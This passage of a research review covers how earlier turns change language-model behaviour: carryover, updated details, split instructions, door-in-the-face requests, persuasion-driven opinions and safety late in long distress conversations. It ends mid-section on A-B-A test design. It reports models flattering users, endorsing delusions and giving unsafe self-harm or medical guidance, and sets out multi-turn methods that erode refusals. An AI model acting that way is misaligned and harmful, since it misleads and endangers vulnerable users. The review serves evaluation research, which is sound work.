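| Factual error, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 3 |

Simhi and colleagues interpret the fall after shuffling as a sign that changing topics weakens carryover. That may be right, but shuffling also separates similar questions, which would reduce the differences even without carryover. The last column is better evidence because it keeps the question fixed. It covers only Llama-3.1-8B, while the other columns average three models, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent persistence of refusals came from the requests being similar. The history probably still has some influence, especially on sycophancy. Simhi and colleagues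 acknowledge that their analysis does not prove causation.

The latest turn predicted the next one best. To measure the influence of a turn further back, the researchers compared an unbroken run of the behaviour with a run in which only the most distant turn lacked it. The difference was much smaller for two or three turns back than for one, but it stayed above zero. Fading carryover would produce this pattern, but so could sorting the questions by similarity, since neighbouring questions tend to be the most alike.

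Li and colleagues found no such rule when they replaced earlier replies. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. About 58% of the replacements made no difference, 32% improved the final score and 11% lowered it. A replacement's effect had almost no correlation with the reply's distance from the end of the conversation (−0.005). Perhaps an old reply can matter as much as a recent one when both contribute to the same task, whereas distant turns are less useful when the questions are separate.

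### Details that the user has changed

Some earlier information should stop influencing the answer. If a user asks for a restaurant in the north of a city and later changes that to the south, the model should search only in the south. But the word "north" remains in the history, and the models in these studies cannot revise their internal representation of it, because each token's representation depends only on the text up to that point. They have to infer from the whole history which detail still applies.

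Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, examined how eight open-weight models handle changes to earlier details in dialogues about travel, restaurants and similar services. They built 214 pairs of conversations for each model. Both conversations in a pair mentioned the same detail in the same place, but one ending kept it and the other replaced it. The researchers then blocked the model from looking back at the original mention and measured how much this lowered the log-odds of the old detail against its replacement.

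Blocking the mention lowered the log-odds by an average of 14.66 when the detail still applied and 6.31 after the user had replaced it, so the update reduced the mention's influence by more than half. The remaining effect does not by itself show that the old detail was misleading the models. Blocking the word "north" makes any model less likely to produce it, and the old detail may have remained a distant second choice throughout.

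Mistakes that models actually made provide stronger evidence. Dokme and Heck reran cases in which a model had searched with an outdated detail, this time blocking the outdated mention. Blocking it corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 47 of 121 (39%) by a Llama model with 8 billion. Blocking unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%.

An update can also lose its advantage over the original mention as the conversation continues. In the turn where the user made the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four of the models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. An evaluator therefore cannot restore the cold arm by telling the model to "ignore my earlier answer."

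Earlier material may still influence a model's answer after the model has judged it to be wrong. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes tests in which models received a faulty draft solution to a number puzzle. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse with the draft than without it, even when it had correctly labelled the draft as incorrect. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft.

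### Large commercial models

Outsiders can observe carryover in commercial models, but they cannot look for a commitment direction in them. Simhi and colleagues tested the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on sorted questions. When the user was unsure but right, sycophancy was 23 points more common after a sycophantic turn in GPT-5 and 40 points more common in Claude Opus 4.5. When the user was confident but wrong, the differences were only 5 and −1 points. They did not run the same-question check on these models, so similar questions may also explain part of the larger differences. The studies by Nam, Huang and Li are better evidence that the history matters in commercial models, because they changed the history while keeping the final request the same.

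Commercial models probably also record their earlier answers in some internal form, since Armstrong found such a record in every model tested, across four families and a wide range of sizes. The effect of that record is much harder to predict, because among the open models it reversed depending on size, training and even the system prompt. Finding a commitment direction in Llama therefore gives no reason to expect that a yes from Claude or GPT will make the next yes either more or less likely.

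It is unclear how much reasoning reduces the influence of earlier turns. A model that works through a sum again can ignore a wrong total in the history, which fits Sinha and colleagues' findings. But the faulty draft still impaired GPT-OSS-20B, which is also a reasoning model. Opinion questions have no calculation to repeat, and a model might even use its earlier answer as a premise in its reasoning.

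An evaluator can still run the behavioural half of Armstrong's experiment on any commercial model whose API accepts a fixed history by writing Yes or No as the earlier reply and comparing the answers that follow. Without access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator would need more than 4,000 runs with each first answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 99.6% to 99.9%.

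## Does the order in which a task is explained change how well it is done?

Language models do much worse on many tasks when the user explains the task over several turns instead of in one message. Only part of this loss is a strict order effect, caused by giving the same information in a different sequence, and few experiments have measured that part separately. The loss is easy to see in tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that must pass tests, whereas an opinion that changes with the order isn't necessarily worse.

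### Cutting an instruction into pieces

Most research on this question builds on an experiment by Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. For example, one school maths problem asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user starts by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later turns. The tested model replies after each turn without being told that more information is coming. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user, choosing whichever remaining piece best fits the conversation and rewording it to suit.

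Each task had three forms. The full form gives the original instruction in one message. The joined form splits the instruction into reworded pieces and lists them as bullet points in one message. In the spread-out form, the user reveals at most one piece per turn. If the joined form scores lower than the full form, the splitting and rewording must have done some harm. If the spread-out form scores lower than the joined form, the cause is spreading the pieces over several turns, including the effect of the model's own replies between them.

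Laban and Hayashi used about 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software functions, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They tested fifteen models, from Llama-3.1-8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each instruction ten times in each form. On average, the models scored 95% as high on the joined form as on the full form, but only 61% as high on the spread-out form. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores out of 100.

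| Task | Full | Joined | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97 | 96 | 68 |
| Database queries | 97 | 95 | 44 |
| Software function calls | 98 | 98 | 36 |
| Maths problems | 90 | 89 | 64 |
| Table descriptions | 55 | 57 | 46 |
| Document summaries | 31 | 32 | 25 |

The true drop in performance may be larger, because models could often try several times in a spread-out conversation, which ended as soon as they gave a right answer. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others.

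Some tasks don't suffer when they are split across turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document just as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. A model can translate each sentence more or less separately, whereas in a word problem about making snowballs, learning that some of them melt changes the whole answer.

### Ability and reliability

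A model can score 60% on ten tasks by always solving the same six, or by solving most of the ten some of the time. Laban and Hayashi use two measures to tell these cases apart. Aptitude is the 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of one task, roughly the model's best case. Unreliability is the 90th-percentile score minus the 10th, roughly the best case minus the worst. They average both measures across tasks. The table follows their example of ten tasks with ten runs each, where every run scores 0 or 100.

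| | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: nine tasks always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Spread out: six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Spread out: three solved in 6 runs of 10, six in 7 of 10, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Spread out: three always solved, five in 6 runs of 10, two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

In the last row, the best case is 100 on eight of the ten tasks, so aptitude is 80. The best and worst cases differ by 100 on five tasks, so unreliability is 50.

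In the real experiment, moving from the full to the spread-out form lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same spread-out instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mainly lose reliability, with only a minor loss of ability. But aptitude, their measure of ability, can stay the same even when the success rate falls steeply. On a task marked right or wrong, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten has the same aptitude as one that succeeds every time.

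Setting the temperature to zero, to remove chance from the choice of words, cut GPT-4o's unreliability on the full form from 17.8 to 2.8 points. On the spread-out form it was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Commercial models do not always give the same output at that setting, and in a live history a small difference in an early reply changes the history the model reads at every later turn.

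### Repeating what the user has said

Laban and Hayashi also tried two fixes on four of the tasks. In the first, the user restates every piece in an extra turn at the end. In the second, the user restates everything so far in every turn.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Joined | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Spread out | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Spread out, restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
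| Spread out, restated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss, but this is hard to use because a developer doesn't know in advance which turn will be the last. Restating in every turn is more practical but recovered only 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

The final restatement contains the same pieces as the joined form, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The latest message contained all the information the models needed, so the earlier turns must have caused the remaining drop. This is why Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to collect their requirements into one message and start a new chat.

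### Newer models

The loss persists in models from 2026, although it has become much smaller in programming. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models. Accuracy averaged 91.7% when the user gave the full instruction at once and 55.4% when the user spread it across turns. The table gives both percentages for three of the models.

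| | Code | Maths | Database | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

These scores are only loosely comparable with those from 2025 because Chen, Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, while Laban and Hayashi accepted a correct answer at any turn.

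Five of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 spread-out database tasks. Models of such different ability rarely score so alike, so something in the test may be limiting them all, perhaps its requirements for the final reply. The limit isn't fixed, though, because the Gemma model's database score rose from 42% to 64% when the researchers trained it to respond to a conversation as it would to the complete instruction. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a similar training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on maths problems.

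Li and colleagues measured how much scores fell on all six original tasks when the user spread the instruction over several messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with the full instruction, but its score fell more than Luna's, so a ranking based on single messages may not hold in conversation.

A few systems avoid most of the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search for documents before they answer. Some lost accuracy just from rewording a question as a set of clues, while others lost it only when the clues came over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-message accuracy.

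### Spacing, length and order

Explaining a task over several turns changes how the information is spaced, how much text the model reads, and often the order in which the information appears. None of these studies separates the effects of all three, but several separate two.

Laban and Hayashi largely removed the effect of order when they chose their tasks. They kept the first piece of each instruction in place, shuffled the rest within a single message, and dropped any instruction that then scored below 80% of its score in full form. Their 39% loss therefore comes mainly from spreading out pieces that could go in almost any order. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) keeps the pieces in a fixed logical order because a random order can create puzzles, such as a change to a variable the user has not yet defined.

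The order of requirements within one message can matter very little. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a test with up to 12 requirements in random order, where a requirement's position explained less than 0.5% of the variation in whether the model met it. The same paper cites an earlier finding that reordering requirements can change performance by up to 25%, so the size of the effect depends on the test. Position also had a visible effect in one of Laban and Hayashi's tasks spread over several turns, in which the user supplied new documents each turn and the model updated a summary. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third.

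Length explains some of the loss but apparently not most of it. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) compared ordinary multi-turn programming with two controls, one with irrelevant earlier turns and one with a longer single message. The longer message lowered scores, but they stayed well above the multi-turn scores, and neither control accounted for the multi-turn drop. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages in conversation, limiting the amount of earlier text helped Claude 4 Sonnet, but its scores remained far below those for a single message. Huang and colleagues recovered some of the loss on maths problems by removing the model's own replies, so those replies are part of the explanation.

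Chen, Chen and colleagues most clearly separated the effect of conversation length from that of content by inserting two extra user messages at the same point in each conversation. When the user asked two questions about an existing requirement and changed nothing, average accuracy fell from 55.4% to 51.0%. When the user instead proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy fell to 47.4%. The task, the right answer and the number of added user messages were the same in both versions, so the further drop of 3.6 points probably came from what the user said.

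The difference grew with repetition. In the four models with detailed results, four rounds of harmless questions lowered accuracy by 8 points, while four rounds of rejected proposals lowered it by 21. Accuracy fell even without a multi-turn conversation, from 91.7% to 84.2%, when the proposal and its rejection came at the end of a single complete message.

### Clarifying early or late

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested order more directly in *Clarification Is Not Correction*. In their opening example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the model assumes a board meeting. The user then explains that the review is about a failed software rollout. The model adds the causes of the failure but keeps the tone of a boardroom presentation.

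The main experiment used 290 tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each task had a full version, one that began with the clarification and one that began with the ambiguous request. All three contained equivalent information by the end. The table shows the percentage of successful answers.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.2 | 62.3 |
| Clarification first | 50.0 | 55.4 |
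| Ambiguous request first | 42.8 | 45.7 |

Pro scored 7 points lower and Flash 10 points lower when the clarification came second instead of first. These drops were larger than the gap between the full version and the one with an early clarification.

Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models settle on an interpretation too early and then patch it, but they warn that recency bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever came last, may explain part of the gap. Its effect here is unclear. The clarification comes last in the lower-scoring version, so a model that favoured the latest message should have followed it well, but might have neglected details of the original request. Lin and colleagues also do not state how many turns each version had, so length is another possible cause.

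A smaller test partly supports their interpretation. After the clarification, the researchers told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the corrected request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge no longer found traces of those assumptions. But almost three-quarters of the answers still failed, so leftover assumptions cannot have been the main problem in that test. The evidence also comes from only two models, both released in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the answers, including its own.

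### Joining failed conversations into one message

In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did the reverse. They took conversations in which a model had failed and put all of the user's facts, constraints and final request into one message. If the model then succeeded, the task was within its ability.

The conversations came from a set of 490 scenarios in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies. In one, the owner of a bakery with two part-time employees plans a modest partnership with a coffee shop, then adds daily 6 am deliveries, a staffed counter, an online store and subscription boxes before asking for a rollout plan. The model should point out that the bakery cannot manage all this. Each addition seems reasonable by itself, and the combined workload may be easier to see when one message lists them all.

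The 64 failures of each type came from four models in an earlier round of the study. As a check, the researchers also joined conversations that the models had passed.

| What the model must do | Failures that passed once joined | Passes that still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of changing requirements | 81% | 91% |
| Satisfy several constraints together | 78% | 92% |
| Apply a hard rule over a preference | 55% | 73% |
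| Notice that a request has outgrown the user's means | 34% | 55% |
| Return to an unsettled decision before planning further ("goal shift") | 2% (1 of 64) | 14% (3 of 22) |

Most of the failures in the first two rows therefore came from how the information reached the model. Luck probably does not explain so many recoveries, because in a separate check, when models went back through the user's turns from one of their own earlier conversations, the verdict changed only 3.6% of the time. But joining the turns removes the spacing, the model's replies and much of the length at once, so these recoveries do not show that a different order would have helped.

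The goal-shift failures, by contrast, seem to have nothing to do with sequence. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that models find it hard to abandon an outdated plan however the information arrives. That may be true, but the check on passed conversations weakens the evidence, because joining each conversation into a single message turned 19 of the 22 passes into failures. If that format makes models fail even where they had succeeded, it was unlikely to turn many of their failures into passes. Goal shift is also partly defined by its sequence, in which the conversation drifts from an open decision to the details of carrying it out. A single message removes that drift, and perhaps also the cues that had helped the models detect it.

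## What happens when other turns come before a sensitive question?

Earlier turns can make a model more or less willing to answer a sensitive question, meaning one it may refuse or answer guardedly. The same turns can have opposite effects on different models.

Survey designers often leave questions about income, sex or drug use until late in an interview. By then the interviewer has had time to build some trust, and a respondent who takes offence and quits has already answered everything else. A language model cannot quit the interview, but building trust first might still affect its answers. A model that learned from human conversation could become more forthcoming after friendly small talk, as a person might.

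Evaluators also build up context because real users seldom open with their most sensitive question, and some problems appear only gradually. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, argue that single-message tests miss harms that accumulate. For example, a chatbot might reinforce a user's false belief a little more with each reply, though each reply may look supportive by itself. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a distressed user notices a chatbot's limits softening and immediately asks for more.

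### A refused request before a smaller one

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 60 questions to nine models. Each question asked for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. There were four arms:

- In the cold arm, the model received only this question.
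- In the harmless-question arm, the user first asked something factual on the same topic, such as what services advertising agencies offer.
- In the larger-request arm, the user first asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed.
- In the unrelated-request arm, the user first made an equally extreme request about a different type of institution.

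Making a larger request first imitates the door-in-the-face technique from social psychology, in which someone asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for less. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of people who heard only the smaller one. Later reviews found that the effect is reliable but usually small.

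Each model received each question ten times in each arm, and its own reply to the first request stayed in the history. Two judge models from other companies received only the final question and its answer. Jordan counted a question as answered only if both judges agreed that the model had provided what the user asked for. The table shows the percentage of questions answered in each arm.

| | Cold | After a harmless question | After an unrelated request | After a larger request |
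|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

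(The figures for the unrelated request come from a separate batch of conversations, in which the cold rates were within about 2 points of those shown.)

The harmless question lowered the rate on all nine models, by 18 points on average. The drop was statistically significant on seven, and the other two, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, answered so rarely in the cold arm that their rates had little room to fall. The drop is the opposite of what rapport would produce. Perhaps a factual question sets a neutral tone that the model then keeps. But Jordan had no arm with a harmless question on another topic, so any earlier turn might have the same effect.

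The apparent effect of the larger request on Haiku 4.5's rate depends on the comparison. The request lowered the rate by 16 points relative to the cold arm, but would seem to have raised it by 13.5 points relative to the harmless question.

### Why the models moved in opposite directions

In the cold arm, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered at similar rates, 29.3% and 24.7%. After the larger request, Opus 5 answered 65.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.7%. On 29 of the 60 questions, the larger request raised Opus 5's rate and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so the gap is not only due to the models reacting to different questions. The larger request also raised the rate for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and lowered it for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. GPT-5.6 Sol answered most often in the cold arm, but Opus 5 did after the larger request.

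The unrelated request helps separate the effect of having just refused something from the effect of the user asking for less. For Opus 5, both effects made an answer more likely. In the separate batch, it answered 27.2% of the time with no earlier request, 44.0% after the unrelated request and 65.5% after the larger version of the same request. For Haiku 4.5, having just refused lowered the rate and asking for less raised it, with rates of 30.8%, 0.3% and 12.7% in the same order. All nine models answered more often after the larger version than after the unrelated request, although the difference was not significant for GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in how one refusal affects the next answer.

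Simhi and colleagues made similar requests in a row, while Jordan used an unrelated request. The unrelated request still lowered the rate significantly on five of the nine models, so Jordan's result is better evidence that a refusal can carry over.

Opus 5 did not always refuse the larger request, so its result needs careful interpretation. Both judges scored its reply as a full refusal in only 57.5% of conversations. Some of the other replies already contained much of the ranking, and after replies that were not full refusals, Opus 5 answered the smaller question at least 97% of the time. After a full refusal, it answered 42.3% of the time. Counting only the full refusals, Jordan still finds a gain of 27 to 34 points, depending on how the questions are weighted. The 27-point gain implies that Opus 5 would have answered those questions only about 15% of the time with no earlier turns.

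Jordan suggests that the models' answers stay consistent with their reasons for refusing earlier. In most cold refusals of these questions, the models said they lacked the knowledge to answer, in words such as "I would be guessing". A model that declined to give an objective ranking for that reason can still offer one hedged opinion without contradicting itself, whereas a model that refused to write a set of instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter set.

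The refusals provide some support for this explanation. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of the larger request with an offer to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. In a related test, the smaller request succeeded more often when the offer already covered it. But this link disappeared once Jordan accounted for what the user was asking for and whether the model had really refused the larger request, so the offer may reflect those factors rather than cause the success. The explanation also doesn't show why an unrelated refusal makes Opus 5 more willing and Haiku 4.5 less so.

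The models that became less willing may not have detected the technique, since none of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic. This is weak evidence, because a model could react to a tactic without mentioning it.

### Requests from refusal benchmarks

The gain did not transfer to requests from public refusal benchmarks. Jordan took requests that a model refused only some of the time and ran each one once in each of the four arms, which gave 399 model-request pairs across six models. No model answered significantly more often after a larger request. Opus 5's answer rate fell by 13.3 points, but it had only 30 requests, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 7. The harmless question did not lower the rate here either, so even the most consistent result of the main experiment may be specific to its questions.

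Most of the benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, whereas the main experiment asked only for opinions. To test whether this difference mattered, Jordan used versions of 265 requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them on all four attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, Jordan would have expected about 29.

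This shows that the type of content strongly affects whether a model refuses in the cold arm. The evidence that it also determines the direction of the order effect is weaker. In a further comparison, the larger request raised the rate by 20.5 points for explanations and opinions and lowered it by 11.7 points for usable content. However, each request ran only once per arm, and the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways.

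About half of Opus 5's refusals in the initial benchmark screening came from a separate filter that stopped the request before or during generation. Jordan excluded these refusals, reasoning that earlier turns cannot change them. An evaluator who counts them with the model's own refusals could therefore underestimate an order effect.

The main results come from a single family of English questions, 24 of them about institutions in the United Kingdom. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote most of the set, and Jordan kept a question only if Opus 5 had refused it at least once in four cold attempts. Eight of the nine models lack a fixed version, so the same test might give different results now. A higher rate is not necessarily better, because a model that names the least honest funeral provider in the country may well be guessing.

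Other studies of the reverse sequence generally find that models comply more often with a harmful request when the conversation builds up to it gradually.

### Asking for an opinion or arguing for one

Many models respond to a direct question about a contested topic by saying that an AI has no personal opinions. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) compared two ways of eliciting an opinion despite this response. In direct conversations, a simulated user asked for the model's opinion and became more insistent over five messages. In indirect conversations, the user debated the topic for five messages without ever asking for an opinion.

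The test covered 13 models and 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, a wealth tax, climate change and free will. For each topic, one simulated user supported a claim, another opposed it and a third was undecided. A judge model then classified the tested model's last reply. Nogueira and colleagues called a model sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with the supporter in one conversation and with the opponent in the other.

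The median model was sycophantic on 50% of topics in direct conversations and 79% in indirect ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 21% to 87% and Llama 4 Maverick from 34% to 95%. The two exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, which stayed low at 5% and 8%, and Kimi K2, which fell from 32% to 24%.

This difference seems to come mainly from the form of the request, not from order. Both types of conversation had five user messages, and the supporter and opponent stated their side in the first message. Nogueira and colleagues also had the judge classify every reply in a sample of 300 conversations. The table shows how often the model sided with a user who had taken a side.

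| | After the first message | After the fifth message |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for an opinion | 22% | 71% |
| User argues | 41% | 78% |

The 19-point gap after the first message cannot be an order effect, because no turns came before that message. By the fifth message, the gap had shrunk to 7 points.

That is much smaller than the gap between 50% and 79%, partly because the two measures differ. A model that always answers that the Earth is round will agree with half of the users who have taken a side, without being sycophantic. The sample includes such agreement, which the classification by topic excludes.

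Order could explain the rise within each type of conversation, but the experiment cannot confirm this because the user's messages also became more forceful. The fifth message might have produced the same answer without the earlier turns, which an evaluator could check by sending it on its own. The simulated user also adapted to each model's replies, so the pressure varied between models. The experiment measured each model's position while the user was still pressing, so it doesn't show whether that position would last after the discussion ended.

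Asking repeatedly can draw out an answer even when the user takes no side. When the undecided user kept asking directly, the models had taken a position in 96% of conversations by the fourth message. The same models may be recorded as neutral if they are asked only once. However, results for a single topic are noisy. When Nogueira and colleagues reran 148 conversations with identical settings, the judge's classification changed in about a fifth of them.

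### Safety late in long conversations

When a user is in distress, a model may respond well at first and worse later. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The statement gives no figures for how often this happens. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's later claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

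In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to test the effect of conversation length. They collected chat logs from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their chatbot use, and cut the logs into excerpts of up to 20 messages. At each user message, the tested model read the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which a judge model scored. These replies were not added to the conversation, so every model read the same history.

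The researchers then added more of the original conversation before each excerpt. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the extra messages and 41.1% with 350 of them. It never helped a user self-harm in the test without extra messages, and the longer history had no detectable effect on how often it helped with harm across the harm categories.

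The two percentages do not cover the same conversations, though. Moore and colleagues included an excerpt at a given history length only if enough messages came before it, so the longer histories come from the longest conversations, which may have been more difficult in other ways. The excerpts for this behaviour also came from only six people.

A long history also contains more bad examples for the model to follow. Moore and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of the number of earlier messages from the effect of how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages was still associated with about 4 points less discouragement of harm and about 4 points more delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion or claiming to be sentient. But the added messages were all part of a troubled conversation, so without a comparison arm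 of 350 harmless messages, the test cannot show whether length alone would have the same effect.

The original chatbot was usually GPT-4o. If GPT-5.4 had talked with the same people from the start, the conversations could have gone in a safer direction long before the 350th message.

Weilnhammer and colleagues generated conversation histories live, running 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges between nine chatbots and simulated users with vulnerabilities such as depression, mania or psychosis. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. However, some conversations stayed safe throughout, and in others the score rose and then fell.

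The rise does not show that longer conversations weaken safeguards. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so their later messages may have been harder to handle. They could also end the conversation once they judged that the chatbot had failed, so the study's design often put the worst reply last.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence of carryover. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more, replaced it with a safer version, and continued both versions of the conversation. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version. The difference was still detectable over five further exchanges, averaging about 0.4 points. Some of this difference may have come through the simulated user, who could also respond differently to a safer reply.

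A model that first replies safely can give unsafe guidance after a single follow-up message. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat a medical problem themselves. The first reply was safe in 2,915 of them, but 61% of those conversations later included unsafe guidance. In nearly nine out of ten of these failures, the unsafe guidance came in the second reply, so a long history cannot be the main cause. The follow-up messages asked for different things from the opening ones, and may have been harder to answer safely.

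The safety of a model's first reply did not reliably predict the safety of its later ones. One model failed less often than GPT-5.4 Mini on the first message (25.8% against 33.8%). But among conversations that began safely, 96.2% of that model's later became unsafe, compared with 70.9% of GPT-5.4 Mini's.

Performance does not always decline as conversations get longer. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system built for mental health conversations that performed about as well in conversations of 11 to 18 turns as in those of 10 or fewer. The difference was not significant, but the test could have missed a small one, and it included too few conversations longer than 18 turns to support firm conclusions about them.

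In conversations about distress, a good answer should sometimes depend on earlier turns. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after signs of suicidal intent, and a model that answers as it would without those turns has missed the warning. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training to address this problem. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI does not give the rates before the change, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

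## How does a test with baseline, challenge and recovery phases work?

A test with baseline, challenge and recovery phases measures an answer before, during and after an attempt to change it. The design comes from single-case research, in which psychologists and medical researchers test a treatment by measuring the same person many times. They call it an A-B-A design, where A stands for measurements without the treatment and B for measurements with it.

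### The A-B-A design

*Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* (Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff, 2013) describes an experiment with four teenagers with type 1 diabetes, who needed to test their blood glucose four times a day. For five days the researchers only counted the tests, which averaged 1.7 a day. For the next five days the teenagers earned vouchers for testing, and the average rose to 5.7. Then the vouchers stopped, and over five more days the average fell to 3.1.

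The baseline phase shows what would probably have happened without the vouchers. It has to be steady, because if the teenagers were already testing more each day, the later rise might have happened anyway. The second phase shows that behaviour changed, but not why. Dallery and colleagues give the example of a stop-smoking programme that starts just as cigarette prices rise. If people then smoke less, either the programme or the price rise could be the cause. If they smoke more again once the programme ends, while prices stay high, the price is a much less likely explanation.

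If the treatment had no effect, the results would have to change by coincidence twice, once when it starts and again when it stops. An A-B-A design still falls short of the usual standard because it has only two changes of phase, and *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* cites guidelines that require at least three opportunities for an effect to appear. Researchers can add a third by starting the treatment again. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* explains that three demonstrations of an effect help rule out outside events and changes over time as explanations.

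A return to baseline can be hard to interpret. The teenagers still tested more often at the end than at the start, perhaps because some of the habit remained. Byrne (2025), in *Within- and Between-Subject Analyses of the Effects of Chronic Xylazine*, kept four flatworms in a solution of xylazine, a veterinary sedative, and timed how long they took to crawl out of the light. All four slowed down in the drug and recovered in clean water, which suggests that the drug had not permanently harmed them. But two had begun to speed up before Byrne removed the drug, so the clean water may not fully explain their recovery.

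### Adapting the design to a model

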